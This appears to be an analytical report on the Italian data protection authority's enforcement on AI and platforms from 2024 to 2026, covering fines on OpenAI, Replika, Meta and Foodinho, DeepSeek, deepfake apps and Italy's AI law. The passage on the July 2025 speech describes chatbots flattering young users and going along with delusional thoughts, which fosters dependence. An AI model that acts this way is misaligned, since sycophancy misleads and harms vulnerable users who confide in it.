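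The Garante told the company to let riders ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest a decision. The company also had to train the staff involved properly and let them ignore the algorithm's output, so that they would not rely on it automatically. These measures are a practical response to a problem Stanzione had raised about Lavender, that human approval can be merely formal. The company also had to check regularly that its algorithms gave correct and accurate results, and to prevent customers' feedback from leading to discrimination.

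The Garante also found that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies outside working hours and, until at least 22 August 2023, even when the app was not active. It banned the company from using facial recognition on riders. The company later asked for more time to comply, and the Garante agreed. The company's first fine had evidently not been enough, since the Garante had already criticised its lack of transparency in 2021.

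### The AI bill

In the introduction to the full report, the Garante again claimed a central role for data protection authorities in supervising AI. It based this claim on its expertise and denied that it was a matter of power. The European Data Protection Board had already supported such a role, and so did the data protection authorities of the G7 countries when the Garante hosted them in Rome in October 2024. All of these bodies had an interest in the outcome, so their agreement is weak evidence. The Foodinho decision supports the claim better, because the Garante had to understand in detail how an algorithm affected people's work.

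The Garante had less success at home. It commented on the government's AI bill at a Senate hearing on 24 July 2024 and in an opinion to the prime minister's office on 2 August. In May 2025 it complained in a written statement to the Chamber of Deputies that the bill did not reflect those comments (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025). Parliament passed the bill that September as Law 132. The argument then moved to the decree on national authorities' powers, on which the Garante's president gave evidence in July 2026 (Stanzione, 2026, *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*).

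Lack of money was a weaker reason to keep the Garante out than it had seemed a year earlier, when the Garante called its funds insufficient. In 2024 it received €50.4 million, nearly all from the state, and committed only €41 million. It explained the surplus partly by slow recruitment. So it did lack staff, but it had the money to hire more.

### What the enforcement was about

The board took 835 decisions in 2024, according to *Privacy watchdog*, Carli and Gagliardi's account of the presentation. Of these, 468 were corrective and sanctioning measures, up from 394 in 2023. Inspections fell from 144 to 130. Fines collected tripled, from about €8 million to more than €24 million. Probably none of that came from OpenAI, since the Garante announced the company's fine eleven days before the end of the year and OpenAI appealed. A single large settlement could account for much of the rise.

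The sums that the Garante imposed give a better idea of its priorities. The table shows five of the larger fines of 2024.

| Company | Subject | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Enel Energia | Telemarketing | €79 million |
| Meta | Election reminders on Facebook and Instagram | €25 million |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | €15 million |
| Eni Plenitude | Telemarketing | €6.4 million |
| Foodinho | Algorithms that manage delivery riders | €5 million |

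These five fines add up to about €130 million, more than five times what the Garante collected that year. Telemarketing accounts for about two thirds of the total and AI for about 15%, even counting the riders' algorithms.

AI probably made up an even smaller share of the cases. In the chapter on electronic communications, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali cited 21 decisions on websites' use of cookies. That chapter's section on AI contains only the GEDI warning, the scraping guidance and a mention of the European task force on ChatGPT. The report's separate chapter on AI is four pages long, the same as in the report on 2022, while the chapter on marketing has 13 pages and the one on employment 25. Page counts are a crude measure, and AI comes up in other chapters too, but these counts fit poorly with the Garante's statement in the introduction that AI pervaded practically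 all its work.

Many of the marketing cases were small. The Garante fined one very small business €5,000 over a single unwanted call, and a phone shop €150,000 for activating SIM cards and services without customers' knowledge. Each counts as much toward the total of 468 as the OpenAI decision. In his speech, Stanzione argued that fines for telemarketing work best alongside prevention and advice. He had reason to look beyond fines, since the Garante had been punishing the same practices for years. He mentioned one fine of over €6 million. The Garante had also approved a code of conduct for the industry and opened talks with the main energy suppliers.

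Organisations reported 2,204 data breaches, a figure that ADVANT Nctm's *2024 Annual Report of the Italian Data Protection Authority to Parliament* (2025) also gives. That was 8% more than in 2023. Reports from private organisations rose by about a third to 1,706, while those from public bodies fell by about a third to 498. The Garante found that most breaches at banks were caused by insiders, typically disloyal employees, while those in healthcare came mainly from outside attackers, who often used ransomware.

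The Garante also received 823 reports from people who feared that someone would publish intimate images of them, nearly three times as many as in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect growing awareness that people can ask the Garante for help before publication. In most cases, it ordered platforms to block the images in advance. Some of the reports concerned deepfakes, on which the Garante took further measures in 2025.

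### The speech of 15 July 2025

Regione Calabria's *Monitoraggio normativo privacy luglio 2025* (2025) lists the report's main themes as biometric data, health, web scraping, generative AI, large platforms, children and cybersecurity. Press accounts quote the speech mostly on platforms and children. The dangers Stanzione stressed in 2025 were closer to the Garante's own work than his gravest example in 2024, a military system over which it had no authority.

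He called it an essential part of Europe's strategy to regulate the "otherwise unlimited private power of platforms", as Carli and Gagliardi reported. Without such rules, he said, Europe risked letting platforms define people's freedoms and the exercise of democracy. He pointed to the EU's new regulation on political advertising, which gives data protection authorities a role in preventing profiling and content selection from distorting democratic life. Most of the regulation's rules were to apply from that October.

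The Garante's fine against Meta concerned an example of such power. Before the general election of September 2022, Meta showed Facebook and Instagram users reminders that linked to the interior ministry's website, and stored data on how they responded. Meta argued that this was a civic service. The Garante answered that no law gave a private company that task, and that Italy strictly limits electoral communication around polling day. The Irish authority, which normally supervises Meta, agreed that the Garante could decide the case because it essentially affected only Italians. In March 2023 the Garante ordered Meta to suspend the processing. Meta did not do so, and the Garante fined it in June 2024.

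This supports Stanzione's view that platforms need outside limits, but it also shows that those limits can work slowly, since the final decision came 21 months after the vote. It is weaker evidence of a threat to democracy. The links led to official information, and the Garante's case rested on the lack of a legal basis. The Garante did not find that the reminders had influenced anyone's vote.

Stanzione warned of "intolerable dangers" from AI, especially for minors. L'Indipendente's *Sempre più adolescenti puntano ai rapporti parasociali con l'IA* (2025) quotes his main example at length. He said that at least one in six people aged 11 to 25 had asked a chatbot for advice, as they might ask a psychologist, and that one in three of these had become dependent on it. Some grew attached because chatbots flatter, console and never judge. He called this the "infinite empathy loop". He said that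 human relationships come to seem complicated and unrewarding by comparison, and that young people withdraw from them.

If his figures are right, about one person in eighteen in that age group depends on a chatbot for advice. But the quoted passage gives no source for the figures and does not define dependence, and the age range includes many adults. L'Indipendente cited as confirmation a survey by the British organisation Internet Matters, in which 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots and 23% sought advice from them. The survey supports the claim that such use is common, but it does not measure dependence. Among vulnerable children, 23% said they had nobody else to talk to, so some of them may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated, rather than becoming isolated through using them.

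His point about flattery is stronger. Chatbots are often too quick to agree with their users, and L'Indipendente cites Stanford University research in which language models tended to go along with distorted or delusional thoughts. A child who confides in a chatbot may therefore get approval when a friend or a psychologist would object. In 2023 Stanzione had already worried about the effect on young people of Replika, a product designed for companionship, but now he was describing the same attachment to chatbots in general.

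He asked for the "utmost rigour" on age verification and, above all, for schools and public institutions to teach children about digital technology. In July 2024 the Garante had approved Agcom's plan for checking ages on pornographic websites. An independent, certified third party identifies the user, and a separate step then confirms to the website that the user is an adult, without revealing their identity. The user has to repeat this confirmation in every session.

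The same approach is harder to apply to chatbots, because the limit is 13 and many children have no identity document to hand. OpenAI's chosen provider, Yoti, offered two methods that required a document and one that estimated age from a selfie. Garante Privacy recorded an average error of 1.79 years for the selfie method, which is too large to separate a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old reliably. Even a perfect age check would not help the adults in Stanzione's figure, who may use any chatbot they like. Any remedy for them would have to come from how companies design their chatbots.

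## The report on 2025 and its presentation in July 2026

Stanzione presented the report on 2025 at the Chamber of Deputies on 2 July 2026. The report is probably the present board's last, since its term ends in 2027 (ADVANT Nctm, *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority*, 2026). The press quoted him on war and the rivalry between states, after quoting him mostly on platforms and children the year before.

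### AI as an "infrastructure of power"

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* quotes Stanzione calling AI the "new infrastructure of power" and the main area in which states now compete. He thought the race for technological independence and supremacy reflected a new idea of sovereignty. According to Zazoom's *IA Garante per la Privacy* (2026), he called the development of AI a "new Cold War". In 2024 he had mentioned that comparison only when discussing the manipulation of information.

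He also returned to cognitive warfare, which he said puts democracies at a disadvantage because they have to protect pluralism and cannot let algorithms manipulate information without betraying themselves. That is true when they run such campaigns themselves, since manipulating opinion would damage what they are defending. It is less clear that they are at a disadvantage in resisting them, because a free press and independent researchers can expose such campaigns.

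His most concrete example was Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. It had refused to let its software be used for mass surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons. Stanzione took this as a sign of "asymmetric interdependence" between the state and big technology companies, in a passage that Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor also quoted. He did not make clear which side he thought was weaker, and the case does not settle it. The American military wanted Anthropic's models, but declared the company a supply-chain risk after the refusal. In 2024 Stanzione had called for politics to set a limit on technology. Here a private company had set one against a government's wishes, and the company could drop it whenever it chose.

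In the introduction to the full report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the Garante described AI as a major source of the growing complexity it faces. But it gave equal weight to bad practices that have persisted despite thirty years of privacy law and that new tools, including AI, have made worse. It said it had repeated well-established principles in hundreds of cases because organisations still had not absorbed them.

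### DeepSeek

The Garante's first big AI case of 2025 concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days. In late January the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

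This limitation was definitive, unlike the provisional one on ChatGPT, but it achieved less. Garante Privacy recorded only partial compliance. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the companies said it was technically impossible to block access to the service from Italy. Their claim is hard to believe, since OpenAI cut off Italian users within a day or so in 2023 and websites routinely block visitors by country.

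The difference probably lies in what each company stood to lose. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and soon opened an office there. DeepSeek's owners had no establishment in the EU for the Garante to fine or inspect. DeepSeek had also published its model for anyone to download, and the order does not apply to other companies that run their own copies. But the order did have an effect elsewhere in Europe, where other authorities opened inquiries into the same companies and a task force of the European Data Protection Board began considering how to deal with developers that have no European office.

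### Fake images of real people

In early October 2025 the Garante imposed a provisional limitation on the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes or pornographic images. The app let anyone, including children, make such images, even of children, without checking whether the person pictured had agreed. It also did not mark the results as artificial. The Garante noted in its press summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, that most of the reported victims were women, some of them well known in entertainment or politics, and that some victims were minors.

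The legal case against Clothoff is easier than the one against ChatGPT. A company that trains a chatbot can argue that it has a legitimate interest in using public text and that any one person's data hardly matters. A company whose app generates fake nude images of a particular woman without her consent has no comparable defence. But enforcement is harder, for the same reason as with DeepSeek. The Garante did not state in the press summary whether Clothoff's operator had obeyed.

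The Garante then issued a broader warning to people who use deepfake tools, naming Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, along with ChatGPT and Clothoff. It said that anyone who generates a realistic image or recording of a real person and shares it without consent may seriously violate that person's rights under the GDPR and may also commit a crime. The Garante only reminded the companies behind these services to design them in line with data protection law.

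Warning users makes some sense because they choose the victim and spread the image. The GDPR does not cover purely private activity, but posting a deepfake online is not purely private. But a warning to millions of unidentified people is a weak measure, because the Garante can investigate only a handful of them. The companies could prevent far more harm by making their tools refuse to produce such images. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* notes that the situation got worse in early 2026 because of Grok, so the warning had not solved the problem.

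Criminal law may be a better deterrent. The AI law that Parliament passed in September 2025 made it an offence to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices of them without their consent. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

### Companion chatbots

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, more than two years after its first order against the chatbot. It confirmed the main faults behind that order: no clear legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and no age check. Luka had since added an age check, but the Garante found it deficient. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

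The press summary lists "relational" AI among the most innovative areas of the Garante's work but leaves out this fine. A week after the presentation, Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale e tutela dei minori* (2026) reported another fine, of €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's. It was imposed on Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Again, the reason was that minors used the chatbots without adequate protection of their data.

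Neither fine addresses the emotional dependence on chatbots that Stanzione warned about in July 2025. A company could state its legal basis, write a clear privacy policy, keep out children and still sell adults a product designed to make them dependent. The new AI law doesn't address this either. It requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI, a rule that depends on the same age checks that companies have found hard to build.

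### Training data and the annulled fine

The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026, in judgment no. 4153. The fine was the Garante's best-known over AI and its main attempt to punish a developer over the data used to train a generative model. The ruling's effect on other developers depends on the court's reasoning. They could rely on it if the court rejected the Garante's view that a developer must choose its legal basis before training, but that view could still stand if the court objected to the Garante's procedure. The press summary covers 2025 and does not mention the judgment.

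By then the Garante was handling AI training less confrontationally. The full report describes an American company with a base in Ireland that runs a social network widely used in Europe. From 3 November 2025 the company would train its generative AI on the data of adult European users, relying on legitimate interest. The report does not name the company, but the date and description fit LinkedIn. The Irish authority, which supervises the company, brought in the Garante and other European authorities to examine the company's documents. The Garante tested whether the users' opt-out worked and looked at a form that people without an account could also use. It then published a guide explaining the training to users.

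The authority's approach to LinkedIn was more practical than its approach to OpenAI, because people could object before training began. Removing one person's data from a model after training is very difficult. But an opt-out only protects people who hear of it and act in time. It also helps non-users less, since someone named in another person's post has little reason to check what LinkedIn does with that post.

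In the press summary, Garante Privacy also called its preventive work against scraping for AI training particularly important, but gave no examples.

European law on AI training may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, which would largely settle the question the Garante had left open since 2023. Others would change the definition of personal data. In the full report, the Garante objected that the new definition would depend on subjective assessments and so create the legal uncertainty the Commission wanted to remove.

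This objection matters for AI because a developer that could not identify the people in a set of records could argue that the records were not personal data in its hands, and that the GDPR therefore did not apply to its use of them. The Garante has an interest in a broad definition of personal data, since its powers depend on it, but it is right that a rule is harder to check when it varies from one company to another. With the European Data Protection Board, it also warned against weakening the AI Act's safeguards through a parallel proposal to simplify that law.

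### Schools, hospitals and offices

The Garante acted more as an adviser when public bodies wanted to use AI. It gave a favourable opinion on a draft education ministry decree that created an AI service on Unica, the ministry's online platform for schools and families, and adopted guidelines on the ethical principles and technical requirements schools must observe. The Garante considered the guidelines especially interesting because they were among the first such documents from a central ministry to its local branches. Schools need this help because the AI Act classifies systems that decide admissions or assess pupils' work as high-risk, and few head teachers can judge such a system on their own.

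In an inquiry into a tender for AI services in the national health service, the Garante repeated principles it had published in 2023. It called blind reliance on technology an unacceptable shortcut and insisted on qualified human supervision throughout a system's life. It also continued talks with the health ministry about the AI platform for primary care that it had discussed in 2024.

One workplace case shows what data protection law can add to the AI Act. An Italian start-up, which Punto Informatico names as Myndoor, had developed an add-on for the messaging services Slack and Teams that used AI to analyse employees' chats, estimate their stress and offer personal advice to those who had chosen to use it. The Garante sent the company a warning. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work only when a system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban probably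 does not cover a tool that reads text. The GDPR still applies. It protects health data and sets strict conditions for consent, which are not met if an employee feels expected to take part.

The Garante also suspended FaceBoarding, a system at Milan's Linate airport that let passengers board by showing their faces. The airport had kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive that the passengers could not properly control. The Garante objected more to the archive than to facial recognition itself, so a system that stores each passenger's data only on their own phone could still be acceptable.

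### The AI law and its decree

Law 132 of 2025, which took effect that October, gave the main tasks under the AI Act to the two agencies named in the government's bill, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for stock markets and insurance supervise AI in their own sectors.

In the full report, Garante Privacy called the law a "missed opportunity (so far)". It objected that Parliament had not made the Garante, or any equally independent body, the market supervisor for high-risk systems that can affect fundamental rights, and had left the authorities that protect those rights out of the national system for coordinating AI supervision.

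The first complaint renewed Stanzione's 2024 argument, which is strongest where the state uses AI. The second is perhaps more useful. If the cybersecurity agency examines a recruitment system for technical faults and the Garante examines it for unlawful use of data, they will duplicate work or contradict each other unless they cooperate.

The words "so far" allowed for a decree that the government was preparing on the powers of the national authorities. The draft also covered the use of AI in training and education. The Garante adopted its opinion on the draft on 14 July 2026, less than two weeks after the presentation (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). Stanzione also gave evidence on the draft to two committees of the Chamber.

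### The board's own independence

The Garante's best argument for supervising AI is that it does not answer to the government, but by July 2026 its independence was in dispute. In late 2025, *Report*, an investigative programme on the public channel Rai 3, had broadcast a series of stories about the board. Opposition parties called on the board's members to resign, but they refused.

On 15 January 2026 the Guardia di Finanza searched the Garante's offices and seized phones and computers. Prima Pagina News' *Roma* (2026) reported that prosecutors suspected embezzlement and corruption and that Stanzione was apparently among those under investigation. These were allegations, not findings of guilt. The search was awkward because the Guardia di Finanza also helps carry out the Garante's inspections. Guido Scorza, one of the four board members, resigned that month. The full report still lists him,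 but the press summary names only Stanzione, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Agostino Ghiglia.

In April the privacy group Progetto Winston Smith published a policy brief, *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* (2026), which treated the Garante's independence as a crucial question that went beyond the politics of the moment. The way the board is chosen supports this view. Parliament elects the members, so political parties choose them, and the board can have party loyalties even if it takes no orders from ministers.

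This weakens Stanzione's case for the Garante as AI supervisor, but it does not make the government's choice better. The prime minister appoints the head of the National Cybersecurity Agency, which ties the agency much more directly to the government. Italy probably needs an independent supervisor for AI that the police or the courts use, and a less partisan way of choosing the supervisor's members.

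### The figures for 2025

The press summary gives these totals for 2025, shown here beside those for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board decisions | 835 | 807 |
| Corrective and sanctioning measures | 468 | 506 |
| Fines collected | over €24 million | over €37 million |
| Data breaches reported to the Garante | 2,204 | 2,415 |
| Inspections | 130 | 130 |
| Referrals to prosecutors | 16 | 65 |
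| Reports about intimate images | 823 | 854 |

The Garante took fewer decisions in 2025, but more of them imposed corrective measures or penalties. Fines collected rose by about half, to €37.7 million according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. *Privacy* attributes this money to the 506 measures, although much of it may again come from older fines.

Referrals to prosecutors changed most sharply, rising fourfold to 65, of which 54 concerned sexually explicit images or videos shared without consent. Reports about intimate images rose by only 4%, so the increase in referrals is unlikely to reflect a growing problem. The Garante had probably begun to pass on cases it would previously have handled alone. Most of the reports concerned "sextortion", in which a stranger threatens to publish intimate material unless the victim pays or sends more. The summary does not separate real images from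 deepfakes, so these figures cannot show how much AI contributed.

Private organisations reported 1,901 of the data breaches, 11% more than in 2024, and public bodies reported 514, 3% more. The Garante also said it had answered 4,288 complaints and 145,846 reports, compared with a combined total of 9,281 in 2023. Its work cannot have grown sixteenfold in two years, so it presumably now counts the many short reports, mostly about unwanted calls, that it used to leave out.

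AI takes up more space in at least one chapter of the full report than it did a year earlier. In the chapter on electronic communications, the section on AI runs to about four pages, compared with about one for the section on cookies. The previous year's AI section covered only three matters. But the 13,557 questions that the Garante's public relations office answered in 2025 were mostly about how to comply with the GDPR. The press summary lists the other subjects people asked about, starting with telemarketing and ending with AI.
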